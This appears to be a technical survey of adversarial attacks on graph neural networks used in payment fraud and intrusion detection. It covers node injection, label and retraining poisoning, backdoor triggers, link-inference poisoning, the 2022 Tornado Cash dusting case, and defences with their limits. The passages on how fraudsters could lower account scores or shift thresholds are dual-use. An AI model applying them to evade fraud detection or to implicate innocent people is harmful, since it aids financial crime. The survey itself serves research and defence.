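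The detector in *ProvAgent* (2026) learns what each kind of program normally does and how much that behaviour varies. A file access that is ordinary for a web browser may be strange for a printing service, so adding it could make the service look more suspicious. In tests on CADETS, ProvAgent's performance remained stable under the mimicry attack published by Goyal and colleagues. However, that attack wasn't designed for ProvAgent, and an intruder who knew how the detector worked could try to add actions that are normal for the program they had taken over.

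## What happens when the model is retrained on a manipulated graph?

Retraining can turn a single evasion into a lasting change in the model. If a payment firm doesn't notice a fraudulent account, the account's links and apparently clean record go into the training data, and the next model may treat similar accounts as honest even after the original account is gone.

### Why firms keep retraining

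Firms retrain because their opponents adapt. *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection, describes developers who submit early versions of their malware to public scanning tools and revise it until no tool detects it. A detector trained only once gradually gets worse. The usual remedy is to retrain it periodically on new samples labeled by experts. In 400 experiments, *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) found that models retrained whenever the data had shifted were much more accurate than models that were never retrained.

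Payment firms also retrain their models. The processor Stripe announced nightly training in an older press release, Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, its models also learn from payments that merchants mark as fraudulent. A firm could keep poisoned data out by never retraining, but fraudsters would soon learn to get past the old model.

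### A problem in two levels

In an evasion attack, the model's parameters θ stay fixed while the attacker searches for additions that cause errors. In a poisoning attack, the defender trains on whatever the attacker has added, so the attacker has to solve one problem inside another:

```
choose additions to maximise   the number of nodes that f(G′, θ*) gets wrong
where                          θ* minimises the training error on G′ and its labels
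subject to                     the budget
```

G′ is the graph with the additions, and f(G′, θ*) is the retrained model's predictions. The second line represents ordinary training by a defender who doesn't know about the attack. Because of this training step, the search takes a lot of computation: testing 1,000 possible additions exactly would mean training 1,000 models. Attack algorithms therefore train a surrogate model, often only partly, and use it to estimate how the real model would change.

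*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) describes poisoning as more damaging than evasion. Poisoning is also harder to aim, because the attacker has to wait for the next training run, which also includes everyone else's new records, whereas someone trying to evade a model quickly learns whether a payment went through. *LoReTTA* (2025) notes that in graphs that change over time, past manipulations quickly lose influence as new edges arrive, and the attacker can't see those edges in advance.

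### Fake nodes with false labels

NIPA, which Sun and colleagues published in 2020, is an early example of poisoning by node injection. At each step, it uses reinforcement learning to choose a fake node, another node to link it to, and a label for the fake node. The reward is 1 if the step makes a simulated classifier less accurate after training, and −1 otherwise.

They tested NIPA on three citation networks, giving the fake nodes average features and about as many links as real nodes. The table shows a GCN's accuracy, in percent, after training on the poisoned graph:

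| Network | No attack | 1% fake nodes | 10% fake nodes | 10%, random labels | 10%, random links and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 77.30 | 70.10 | 62.02 | 63.01 | 71.47 |
| Cora-ML | 85.38 | 79.02 | 69.81 | 72.06 | 75.64 |
| Pubmed | 85.55 | 82.42 | 69.01 | 70.42 | 77.02 |

Choosing the labels carefully adds only one or two points to the damage, so the choice of links matters more. But even random labels give the model false information to learn from. The GCN trains on about 10% of the real nodes, whereas every fake node has a label, so with 10% fake nodes, about half of the training labels come from the attacker.

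The fake nodes also stay in the graph when the trained model makes its predictions, so the losses combine the effect of worse parameters with the effect of bad neighbours. An attacker could achieve the second effect without any retraining.

Some later work assumes a weaker attacker. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) defines poisoning so that injected nodes carry no training labels. In *Devil's Hand* (2025), the attacker adds fake nodes without knowing anything about the model or the targets' features, labels or neighbours. This attack is aimed at systems designed to collect graph data from users privately. *Trust-But-Verify* (2026) reports that researchers have hardly explored defences for such systems.

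### Can an outsider influence the labels?

An outsider can influence some labels, though seldom as freely as NIPA assumes. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) names the chargeback as one of the most common fraud labels in online shopping. In a chargeback, a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank returns the money. Customers can dispute purchases they made themselves, which the industry calls friendly fraud. If the firm believes them, it labels a legitimate payment as fraud in the training data.

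False disputes seem to be common. In Visa's *MRC Vegas 2026*, 64% of more than 1,200 merchants surveyed reported an increase in this kind of misuse. Digital Transactions' *Nearly 44% of Chargebacks Are Labeled Friendly Fraud, Finds a Chargebacks911 Report* (2026) puts the share of chargebacks labeled friendly fraud at 43.8%, but the figure comes from a company that sells chargeback management. Most of these customers presumably want their money back and have no interest in the model. False disputes are a slow and conspicuous way to poison a model, since each needs a purchase and a card that the bank can trace.

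A false "honest" label is easier for a fraudster to get, because they only have to go unnoticed. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains that investigators can check only some alerts, and that payments without an alert stay unlabelled unless a customer reports them. Reliable labels can take weeks or months to arrive, according to *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026). A firm that retrains every night and counts unreported payments as honest will therefore train on recent fraud labelled as honest. Some fraud never produces a complaint, such as when a group buys up subsidised cooking oil to resell, because no cardholder loses money.

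False alarms can also stay in the training data as fraud, because a firm never learns whether a payment it blocked was really fraudulent (*Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, 2022). *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) calls it an "ML model feedback loop" when a model's decisions change its later training data. An attacker who gets an honest customer blocked could create a lasting fraud label this way, without filing a dispute.

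False labels can affect predictions before any retraining if the model uses old labels as inputs. *Spatio-Temporal Directed Graph Learning for Account Takeover Fraud Detection* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Byron and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model at the American bank Capital One. Each node is an online session, with edges from earlier sessions that used the same account, device or internet address. The model receives the number of linked sessions with known labels, the number and share of those that were fraudulent, and whether any were. These inputs raised its AUC from 82.27 to 84.46.

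If a device has one session labelled fraudulent and one labelled honest, its fraudulent share is 0.5. Eight more fraudulent sessions that the bank labels honest would reduce the share to 0.1, but the fourth input would still indicate a known fraud.

A GCN can be very sensitive to false labels if the attacker chooses which ones to change. In *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026) applied an existing attack to Cora-ML. Changing 28 training labels, 10% of the total, lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 64.7%. Their defence, which looks for labels that differ from those of neighbouring nodes, raised accuracy under this attack to 77.7%. It gave no benefit against the same attack on a heterophilous graph, which is a concern for fraud detection.

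In these experiments, the attacker can change any training label within the budget. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Strong Target Attack on Hypergraph Neural Networks*, with separate budgets for labels and links. In their medical example, someone relabels high-risk samples so that the model classifies such patients as healthy. This requires access to the records, so the threat comes mainly from insiders.

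### How undetected fraud moves the threshold

The errors can build up. Suppose a payment firm sets its threshold halfway between the average scores of accounts labelled honest and accounts labelled fraudulent. Its 90 honest accounts average 0.2 and its ten fraudulent ones average 0.8, so the threshold is 0.5.

The account in our earlier payment example scored 0.6, and its owner needed three spotless new accounts to bring it down to 0.47. Suppose a group does this for 30 such accounts. Nobody reports them, so the firm adds them to the training data as honest:

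```
honest average = (90 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.47) / 120 = 0.268
new threshold  = (0.268 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.534
```

Two new accounts, which bring the score down to 0.50, are now enough. If the group brings in another 30 fraudulent accounts before each retraining and always uses as few new accounts as it can, the threshold keeps rising:

| | Threshold | New accounts needed per fraudulent account | Resulting score |
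|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.500 | 3 | 0.47 |
| After one retraining | 0.534 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After two | 0.557 | 1 | 0.54 |
| After three | 0.576 | 1 | 0.54 |

The table leaves out the spotless accounts. Including them would change the first two new thresholds by less than 0.01. After two retrainings, any other fraudster who scores 0.55 also goes undetected, without adding anything.

The shift is this large only because the group is large compared with the firm. With 90,000 honest accounts, the first 30 fraudulent ones would raise the threshold by less than 0.0001. Correct labels can reverse the effect. If the firm identified half of the 30 accounts before the first retraining, the average fraud score would fall to 0.60 and the threshold to 0.42. Three new accounts would no longer be enough, but the firm would now flag payments from honest customers who score between 0.42 and 0.5.

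Researchers have produced this kind of drift in detectors that don't use graphs. *BEBP* (2018) repeatedly gave intrusion detectors samples that they only just accepted as normal. After several rounds of retraining, the detectors were significantly worse at recognising attacks. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) explains that the poisoned samples must get past the current detector, and that an attacker who doesn't know the training schedule has to keep sending them.

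There is less evidence for graph-based detectors, and some of it is reassuring. *METANOIA* (2025) discusses ShadeWatcher, a system that looks for intrusions in provenance graphs. ShadeWatcher still detected an attack after its developers had put a day of that attack's data into the training set, and the METANOIA system also did well in a similar test. But these tests used ordinary attack data, which is milder than data chosen to shift the model. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists gradual poisoning over many training cycles as a subject for future research.

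### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, a type of poisoning attack, the attacker plants a pattern, called a trigger, in the training graph so that the model learns to associate it with a particular output. The trigger is often a few added nodes with particular features and links. The retrained model behaves normally until someone attaches the trigger to a node, and then it gives the attacker's chosen output. At a payment firm, the trigger might be a small cluster of accounts that causes the model to classify any account linked to it as honest. Checking the model's accuracy on ordinary accounts would not reveal the backdoor.

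Many backdoor attacks assume that the attacker can also assign labels, as in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025). In *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026) consider this impractical because a company's experts usually assign the labels and store them in protected systems. Their attacker attaches triggers only to training nodes that already have the desired label.

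This restriction weakens older methods. When the firm has correctly labelled an account as honest, the model can already predict that label from the account's features and real neighbours, so it learns little from the trigger. Zhang, Ma and Dai therefore pick nodes that are hard to classify for a model trained without triggers. They use a surrogate model to design triggers that influence its predictions more than the real neighbours do.

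On Pubmed, attaching the trigger made a GCN give the attacker's chosen output for 96.75% of test nodes, compared with 71.24% for the best older method. Accuracy on nodes without a trigger was 86.03%, almost the same as for a model with no backdoor (86.38%). On a larger citation network, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against each of eight defences, including four that the researchers designed specifically to stop it.

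The attacker needs the training graph, some of its labels, and the ability to link new nodes to chosen training nodes, but not the target model's parameters. A fraudster could try to create those links using their own old accounts that the firm has come to regard as honest. The researchers recommend restricting write access to training graphs. A payment firm can't do this completely, because its customers write to the graph every time they pay, but it can choose which accounts to train on.

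### Poisoning that exposes private links

Manipulating the training graph can also make a model reveal more about the people in it. *CGP* (Tian, Hu and Ye, 2023) gives the example of a service that predicts who will catch a disease from users' infection histories and social contacts. An attacker who sees the predictions tries to work out who knows whom. Because message passing makes linked nodes more alike, two people with very similar outputs are more likely to be connected.

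Their method, centroid-guided poisoning, strengthens this tendency. The attacker controls up to 5% of the nodes and changes only the links among them, which make up about 0.25% of all links. The method clusters all the nodes by their outputs and finds each cluster's centroid, or average. It then links the attacker's outlying nodes to others nearer the centroid of the same cluster, and removes links between the attacker's nodes in different clusters. After retraining, the outputs form tighter clusters, which makes the real links easier to infer.

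The table shows the F1 scores of two methods for inferring links. The simpler one guesses that the pairs of nodes with the most similar outputs are linked. The other trains a classifier on the links among the attacker's own nodes, which the attacker already knows.

| Network | Similarity only | Similarity, with poisoning | Trained classifier | Trained classifier, with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
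| Cora | 0.808 | 0.831 | 0.935 | 0.952 |
| Citeseer | 0.854 | 0.874 | 0.912 | 0.958 |
| Political blogs | 0.767 | 0.776 | 0.938 | 0.952 |

Tian and colleagues report a gain from poisoning of up to 4%. On the political blogs and Cora, attackers gained far more by learning from nodes they controlled than by poisoning. With both techniques, controlling just 1% of the blogs was enough for an F1 score of 0.923.

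The "malicious" nodes in these tests were a random 5% of the existing nodes and kept their real links to other people. A newly registered account would have no such links, so the results apply better to an attacker who bribes existing users or takes over their accounts. The attacker in these tests also sees the model's outputs for every node, which a service would not reveal if it showed users only their own results.

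## How much of this could happen outside the laboratory?

Researchers who design injection attacks usually call them practical, while sceptics doubt that real offenders could carry them out as published.

One reason to take injection seriously is that anyone can post a review, make a payment or upload a paper, whereas changing existing records requires permission and, as Lan and Yuan point out, can set off a firm's alarms. Offenders already run groups of accounts and change tactics when a detector catches them, so they might find additions that work by trial and error, without understanding gradients. The additions don't need to be finely tuned either. In the MonTi experiments, copying the features of random real articles caused most of the damage to one detector. Kohli and Sikdar describe their method as immediately applicable to any deployed GNN that uses message passing.

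Sceptics reply that the published attacks assume much more than permission to add a record. The attacker typically sees the whole graph, can link to any node in it, sets features directly, gets free accounts and faces no penalty for failed attempts. The operator is assumed to rely on the model alone, without other rules or staff to catch abuse. Most tests use standard models and small networks of scientific papers. Bahi finds that the architectures that top public leaderboards are seldom deployed, so a firm's model may differ from any that researchers have attacked. An attacker who lacks even one of these advantages may do far less damage than the published figures suggest.

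### What the attacker can see and ask

How much of a graph an outsider can see depends on who holds the records. Anyone can download a citation network or the payments on a public blockchain, but a bank's customers see only their own payments. The gangs in MonTi can see strangers' links and features, even in the insurance data.

Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, tested a more realistic attacker. Heijmans's earlier attack could redirect payments between strangers. The new attacker can redirect only illicit payments, and only to accounts that take part in at least one illicit payment in the data. The senders, amounts and dates stay the same. This resembles the use of mule accounts, whose owners pass on criminal money for someone else. Heijmans and colleagues list routing money through intermediary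 accounts as a documented way to evade detection.

The attack, which redirects illicit payments, was tested on two synthetic sets of bank transactions. The detector's area under the precision-recall curve fell by up to a fifth of its original value when the attacker could redirect as many as half of the illicit payments, and by less than 5% when the attacker redirected 5% or fewer. Redirecting payments at random did much less damage, so the attacker has to know which ones to move. The test favours the attacker, who knows the detector's parameters and the whole graph. It may also treat unrelated offenders as one organisation, since any criminal account in the data can receive the redirected money.

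An attacker who doesn't have the model's parameters has to query the model or train a surrogate. An attacker who queries it as a customer has to pay for each query, spend time on it and may lose the account. Using a surrogate avoids these problems, but *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) points out that surrogates may work less well when they differ from the target.

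*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* gives some idea of what an attacker can do with a surrogate. It retested seven attacks that change links between existing nodes, so its results apply only indirectly to node injection. With one change per target, the best attack made a GCN misclassify 32.13% of its targets on Cora. Chen, Li and colleagues had flipped 79.57% of nodes by trying every possible added link on the model itself. The benchmark deliberately included targets with many links, which explains part of the difference, but direct access to the model probably explains some of it too.

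One of the seven attacks was deliberately naive. It uses no gradients or surrogate model and chooses links based on the nodes' features and how many links each node has. Against defended models on three citation networks, it did the most damage in 19 of the 45 evasion tests, partly because no attack did much damage to the best defence. With one change, the naive attack caused errors on about 5% to 7% of that defence's targets, and no rival exceeded 8.4%. So an offender who knows little may do about as well as an expert against a well-defended model.

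The size of real graphs also makes many attacks harder, but an attacker interested in one account can ignore most of the graph. Only three of the seven attacks finished within 120 hours on a network of 169,343 papers, and Meituan's graph has 5.7 million users. The most effective of the three works only with the area around its target. It made a GCN misclassify 36.67% of targets with one change and 58.67% with five. Well-connected accounts would be harder to affect. On the smaller networks, the attacks succeeded against only 5% to 28% of the targets with the most links, even when the model had no defence.

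### From a list of numbers to a readable paper

The gap between features and records is easiest to measure when the records are texts. *Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studied attacks in which the attacker has to write the fake papers instead of inserting lists of numbers. On Cora, the attacker could add 60 papers with up to 20 links each, enough to increase the number of papers by about 2% and links by about 23%. The attacker could see the graph and the known labels, but not the defender's model.

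The first method starts with a list of numbers that would mislead a GNN and uses a program to turn it back into text, but few such lists correspond to anything a person could write. On Cora, the features of the generated text had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 to the intended ones. The similarity rose to 0.67 when Lei and colleagues made the attack favour features like those of real papers, but the text was still incoherent.

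In the second method, the language model GPT-3.5 writes fluent abstracts that are meant to confuse the GNN. Some are about unrelated subjects, such as sport, and others claim to combine every topic in the network. The table shows the accuracy of a GCN, in percent, under the most damaging version of each attack:

| What the attacker adds | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.19 | 87.91 |
| Features without any text | 31.14 | 38.32 |
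| Incoherent text made from harmful features | 65.77 | 58.56 |
| Fluent text from a language model | 80.78 | 75.41 |

On Cora, the attack without text cost the GCN 56 points of accuracy. Fluent text cost it about six.

Lei and colleagues' third method is a compromise for use against defenders who record only which of 500 common words each paper contains. An algorithm picks the most harmful words, and a language model writes a text that includes them and avoids the rest of the 500. This lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora from 86.48% to about 48%.

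A filter that removes links between dissimilar papers would hardly restrict the choice of words. Suppose the target paper contains k words from the list, the fake one may contain m, and their cosine similarity must be at least c. Lei and colleagues proved that the number of words the fake paper can take from other subjects is at most

```
b = m − c × √(m × k)
```

rounded down. An average Cora paper contains about 30 of the 500 words. If the fake one also contains 30 and the threshold is 0.1, as in their experiments, 27 of its words can come from other subjects.

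Writing the text is harder. As the list of required words grew, the language models left out more of them. On Cora, the attack worked best with about 50 required words, and longer lists weakened it. On Pubmed, GPT-3.5 could no longer write meaningful text on the required topic once the list reached 75 words. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current ones would probably handle longer lists.

The attacker also has to guess how the defender turns text into numbers, and a better writer wouldn't solve that problem. When the defender encoded the text with a neural network instead of the word list, the same fake papers left accuracy at about 78%. The defender could also skip the GNN and ask a language model to classify each paper from its text and its neighbours' texts. On Cora, this was less accurate than the GNN before the attack, at 78.64%, but the attack lowered it only to 74.81%.

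These results support the sceptics, but only for text. Heijmans and colleagues avoid the problem for payments by leaving every amount and date unchanged. An attacker who sends ordinary network traffic also avoids it, because the features come from the traffic itself.

### What accounts cost, and who already has them

Fake accounts are cheap where a phone code is the only check. MonTi's gangs added an average of 19 to 52 nodes, depending on the dataset. If each node needed its own account, 52 phone checks at the average American price of $0.26 would cost about $14. Devices and purchases would then cost more, and building up a believable history would take time.

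Some offenders also get accounts with a history by recruiting other people. Li and colleagues studied 315 reported cases of promotion abuse at Meituan from the second half of 2024. The cases involved 5,373 fraudsters, or about 17 per case, so real groups are about as large as some of the simulated additions. Meituan limits how much each account can buy at a promotional price. To get around this limit and avoid detection, organisers often paid ordinary customers in cash or gifts to place orders. Dealers who faked sales for cashback also recruited friends, relatives and strangers.

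The recruits' accounts have histories of real purchases, which an attack algorithm would struggle to imitate. Li and colleagues call this camouflage opportunistic because the recruits keep shopping for themselves and aren't trying to look normal. But their fraudulent orders also create incriminating links between them, through shared products, dates and promotions. A group trying to mislead a GNN would want links that look innocent. The accounts needed for an injection attack therefore exist, but the Meituan cases don't show anyone using them for that purpose.

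### Unwanted coins from a sanctioned mixer

In August 2022, an unknown person showed how links from Tornado Cash, a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain, can make innocent people look guilty. People pay coins into a mixer's common pool and later withdraw them to other addresses, which hides who paid whom. On 8 August, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, which North Korean hackers had used to launder stolen money.

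Within days, someone used the mixer to send small sums to well-known people, a practice called dusting. The security firm PeckShield counted more than 600 addresses that received them, according to Blockworks' *DeFi Web Apps Block Users Hit by Tornado Cash 'Dust Attack'*. The recipients included Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, and the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon. Blockworks puts each payment at 0.01 ether, Ethereum's currency, but ForkLog reproduces a post in which one recipient, the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun, gives the amount as 0.1 ether, or about $190 at the time. At that price, 600 payments would have cost whoever was behind the prank or protest more than $110,000.

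The lending service Aave then blocked Sun and the newsletter writer Anthony Sassano from its website. The Block's *Aave says on-chain wallet address censorship would require DAO consensus* (2022) reports that Aave blamed its own faulty set-up of a screening service from TRM Labs and said it had fixed the error. Sassano confirmed he could use the site again. Blockworks says the websites of the exchanges Uniswap and Balancer also reportedly blocked users whom TRM's data had flagged. These blocks covered only the websites, and people could still reach the underlying programs on the blockchain by other routes.

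TRM Labs offers separate checks for addresses that are under sanctions, those that have dealt directly with a sanctioned address, and those connected to one through intermediaries. Each client decides which checks to use and whom to block. TRM acknowledged that many users with "unintentional" exposure had lost access to platforms. Neither TRM's description nor the news reports show that a GNN played any part.

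A GNN could make a similar mistake. A rule that blocks anyone who has received money from a sanctioned address works like the maximum in the earlier payment example. A mean would leave a newcomer more exposed than a celebrity, who would be fairly safe with thousands of contacts. Suppose a new customer has a risk of 0.2 and their only contact has a risk of 0.1. Payments from seven accounts with a risk of 0.9 would raise the customer's score from 0.15 to 0.5, and the firm would flag the account.

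The recipients could do little to prevent this. *Liquefaction* (2024) explains that most blockchains give users no way to refuse a transfer, and that a dusted account may lose access to exchanges or have its assets frozen. David Hoffman, an investor who received unwanted coins, joined a lawsuit against the Treasury. According to Blockworks' *Coin Center Sues Over Treasury's Tornado Cash Sanctions*, the plaintiffs argued that the sanctions let anyone implicate him by sending him more coins.

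The links also had legal consequences. Recipients had to report the coins to OFAC and might need a licence to use them, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray in *OFAC Issues FAQs to Clarify Tornado Cash Sanctions*. On 13 September 2022, about a month after the blocks, OFAC published guidance that its rules technically applied to dusting, but that it would not prioritise action over late reports from people with no other connection to sanctions. Crowdfund Insider reproduced the guidance in *US Department of Treasury, Office of Foreign Assets Control, Posts FAQ* (2022). A court ruled in November 2024 that OFAC had exceeded its authority, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to the law firm Steptoe in *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*.

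TRM lets its clients ignore small payments and payments made before the sanctions began. Ignoring small payments would have spared the dusted users, but it would also help launderers who split a large sum into small payments.

### Rules and people around the model

Aave's system blocked users automatically. TRM notes that websites like Aave's often run with little human involvement, while centralised exchanges usually have staff who review alerts before acting. A reviewer who saw one unsolicited payment to a talk-show host would probably have dismissed the alert.

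Reviewing alerts does less to catch a hidden offender. Staff who see only cases the model has flagged, as at WeChat Pay, may never see an account whose owner has lowered its score. Fixed rules can still catch the account if they use information that the added links don't change, such as payment amounts.

People who never look at the model's output can also notice suspicious activity. Most of the reports behind Meituan's 315 cases came from delivery drivers and local dealers. A driver might notice that one dealer keeps receiving large shipments of the same product. Adding innocent links to the graph wouldn't hide those shipments from the driver.

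The payment company Curve combines automatic blocks with human review. Its graph links users who share devices, payment cards or contact details, and its analysts search the graph with written queries instead of a GNN. An offender would have to reuse a stranger's device, card or contact details to link to them, which is harder than sending a payment. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that the automatic blocks prevented about $12 million in losses in 2025, and that the queries were about 72% accurate in identifying fraudulent users. If that means 72% of the flagged users were fraudsters, about 28% were innocent, even without anyone trying to incriminate them.

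### Why confirmed attacks are hard to find

No public report appears to show an outsider deceiving a deployed GNN by adding accounts or links. The closest cases each lack some part of this. The Meituan case involves real offenders and a deployed GNN, but there is no evidence that the offenders tried to manipulate its scores. The dusting changed a real graph and affected real decisions, but those decisions came from screening rules rather than a GNN.

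Criminals on Ethereum also create unwanted links in large numbers for a different purpose. In address poisoning, they send someone a tiny or worthless transfer from an address that resembles one the person already uses, hoping that the victim will later copy the wrong address from their payment history. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (2026) traced thousands of such transfers to the addresses used to coordinate them. These transfers would also become edges in a graph built from the same payment records.

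Firms rarely explain why they don't disclose attacks, but there are some likely reasons. Describing which links had lowered a score would teach other offenders how to lower theirs. It might also worry the firm's customers and prompt questions from regulators. Even harmless details, such as the insurer's rules for linking claims in the MonTi study, can be sensitive.

Information about blocked users is also scarce. Uniswap's figures became public only because one of its engineers briefly posted them online, according to The Block's *Uniswap has blocked 253 crypto addresses related to stolen funds or sanctions* (2022). By those figures, the company had blocked 253 addresses in four months, and at first these included some with only indirect links to sanctioned addresses. Thirty of the blocked addresses had readable names registered to them, and an outside developer thought most of those thirty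 belonged to legitimate users.

Many firms may not know that anyone has attacked their model. After a successful evasion, the account looks ordinary, so the firm has no reason to examine it unless someone complains. If the fraud comes to light, the records show whom the offender paid, but not whether the purpose was to change a score.

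## Which defences work, and against what?

Most defences stop some kinds of addition and miss others, and an attacker who knows the defence can usually find the ones it misses. A payment firm can apply defences when it builds the graph, inside the model, or after the model produces a score. Defences at each point also affect honest customers, often those with the fewest links.

### Controls on accounts and links

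In the payment example, the account has a risk of 0.6 and its four neighbours have a mean risk of 0.6. Its owner brings the account's score below the threshold of 0.5 by paying three new accounts with a risk of 0. The table shows what the owner would need if the firm added one control at a time.

| Control | What the owner needs to clear the account | Honest people it burdens |
|---|---|---|
| An identity document for each account | Three documents, or three recruits | People without accepted documents |
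| Only one new link counts per week | Three new accounts and about two weeks | New shops, which gain many customers at once |
| A link counts one fifth for its first 90 days | Eleven new accounts, or three and a 90-day wait | People whose reliable contacts are all recent |
| A link counts in proportion to the money sent | One new account and just over $200 | Anyone who makes one large payment to a risky seller |
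| A link counts only after both sides have paid | Three new accounts that send money back | People who pay shops and rarely receive money |

Identity checks raise the price of each new account, but they don't stop organisers who recruit real customers, as in the Meituan cases.

Weighting links by value is weaker than it looks. Suppose each old neighbour has received $100 and the owner sends x dollars to one new account:

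```
score = 0.3 + 0.5 × 240 / (400 + x)
```

The score falls below 0.5 once x exceeds 200, so one account has the same effect as three. The owner also controls the account that receives the money, and can get it back, minus the fees.

Discounting recent links protects established customers but not new ones. If all four of a customer's links are recent, each is weighted by one fifth, so the factor cancels out of the mean and three new accounts are again enough. The discount also disadvantages customers who are trying to move away from disreputable contacts, because their new, reputable contacts count for little.

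Creating a link only when both accounts act does little against an owner who controls both. It works much better against people who try to incriminate a stranger. The celebrities who received coins from Tornado Cash never sent any back, so the coins would have created no links under this rule.

A range check stops absurd feature values, and rescaling can limit extreme values further. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, a set of standard graphs and tests, transform each feature x before the model reads it:

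```
x′ = (2/π) × arctan( (x − mean) / standard deviation )
```

A value one standard deviation above the mean becomes 0.5, and a value 100 standard deviations above it becomes 0.994, only about twice as much. But the model can then barely distinguish an unusually rich customer, at ten standard deviations (0.94), from an impossible one. Neither measure stops an attacker who combines many ordinary values in a harmful way.

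Published attack experiments usually assume that the attacker can create accounts for free and link them immediately, so they don't measure how much controls on account creation and linking would help in practice.

### Dropping links between unlike nodes

Inside the model, the best-known defence drops or weakens links between dissimilar nodes. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, start from the observation that the most damaging attacks add links between nodes with different features and labels. In each round of message passing, their method calculates the cosine similarity s between a node u and each neighbour v, and sets

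```
weight(u,v) = s(u,v) / (sum of s over u's neighbours) × n / (n + 1)
```

where n is the number of neighbours with a similarity other than zero. The node's own vector gets the remaining 1/(n + 1). If four neighbours have similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the last gets a weight of about 0.03 and the first two get 0.29 each. A small learned function then decides from these weights which links to drop entirely. The method also carries over part of each weight from the previous round, so that the graph doesn't change too abruptly during training.

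In one test, Zhang and Zitnik attacked the links of selected papers in Cora and then trained a GCN on the altered graph. The GCN classified 25.0% of those papers correctly without a defence, 70.5% with GNNGuard, and 52.5% with the best of three older defences. On a graph of interacting proteins, where the model predicts which diseases a protein may cause, GNNGuard raised accuracy only from 21.5% to 43.0%. The researchers had selected nodes that a model classified correctly before the attack, so even the Cora result falls short of a full recovery.

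Node features may be a poor guide to which links are genuine, especially on a heterophilous graph. For such graphs, Zhang and Zitnik compare the pattern of connections around two nodes instead of the nodes' features. On artificial heterophilous graphs, this change raised a GCN's accuracy under attack from 38.5% to 71.5%. However, the designer has to know which kind of similarity matters. In tests reported in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, GNNGuard deleted every edge of a heterophilous network called Chameleon. Attacks on the links then changed no predictions, but the model was no longer using the graph.

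GNNGuard ranked first among the defences tested in the same benchmark on three homophilous citation networks. With one change per target, the seven attacks caused errors on an average of 5.01% of targets when made after training and 5.92% when made before it.

GNNGuard does less well against new nodes that resemble their neighbours. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, tested it on Cora-ML against the attack by Chen and colleagues, which favours such nodes. Injecting 50 nodes reduced accuracy from 79.2% to 74.5% with GNNGuard, and from 81.6% to 76.4% with an undefended GCN.

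In a payment graph, dropping links between accounts with very different records would help a person whom a stranger tries to incriminate through such a link. But it would hurt a new customer whose only link is to a landlord or an employer, because the model would then have only a few days of the customer's own payments to use.

### Pooling that limits outliers

Another approach keeps the links but replaces the mean with something like a median, which a few extreme values can't change much. Suppose an account has 40 neighbours with the same mix of risks as in the payment example. Their median risk is 0.7, so the account's score is 0.65. Adding one neighbour lowers the score to 0.60, whether that neighbour's value is 0 or −1,000. With a mean, a single added value below −7.6 would have cleared the account.

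The median does not protect against many added accounts with ordinary values. With four neighbours, adding three accounts with a risk of 0 lowers the median to 0.2 and the score to 0.4. The owner needs three under the mean as well. With 40 neighbours, the owner needs 21 added accounts under either rule.

*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) introduced the Soft Median, a version that gradient-based training can handle. It takes a weighted average in which a neighbour's weight shrinks with its distance from the true median:

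```
weight = e^( −β × distance from the median )
```

The constant β sets how quickly the weight shrinks. The paper proves that the Soft Median's breakdown point approaches one half in large neighbourhoods. An attacker therefore needs about as many new neighbours as the account already has to push the result arbitrarily far, which means only one for a customer with one link.

*Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) reported that its robust aggregation method beat other defences by a relative margin of up to 450%. Later tests with stronger attacks were less favourable to this type of defence. In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023), Hou, Feng and colleagues attacked a range of defended models directly instead of using a surrogate. Only the Soft Median and two related methods clearly beat an undefended GCN. With larger attack budgets, all three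 became less accurate than a network that ignores the edges.

Hou and colleagues explain the decline by the way these methods treat outliers. Each added neighbour still pulls the result a little, and the pulls accumulate. Their own method, RUNG, reduces the pull to zero for any neighbour that differs from the node by γ or more. For a difference y, and leaving out a correction for the number of links, the pull is proportional to

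```
1 − y/γ   if y < γ,   and 0 otherwise
```

If γ is 0.5, neighbours with a risk of 0 have no effect on an account with a risk of 0.6, however many there are. But a genuine neighbour with a risk of 0.2 also keeps only a fifth of its influence, and that neighbour may be the best evidence in an honest customer's favour. An attacker can respond by giving new accounts a risk closer to 0.6, but will then need more of them.

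In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, RUNG was the best defence on two heterophilous networks. With one change per target, attacks made after training caused errors on at most 2.67% of targets, while attacks made before training caused errors on about 6% to 21%.

### Training on attacked graphs

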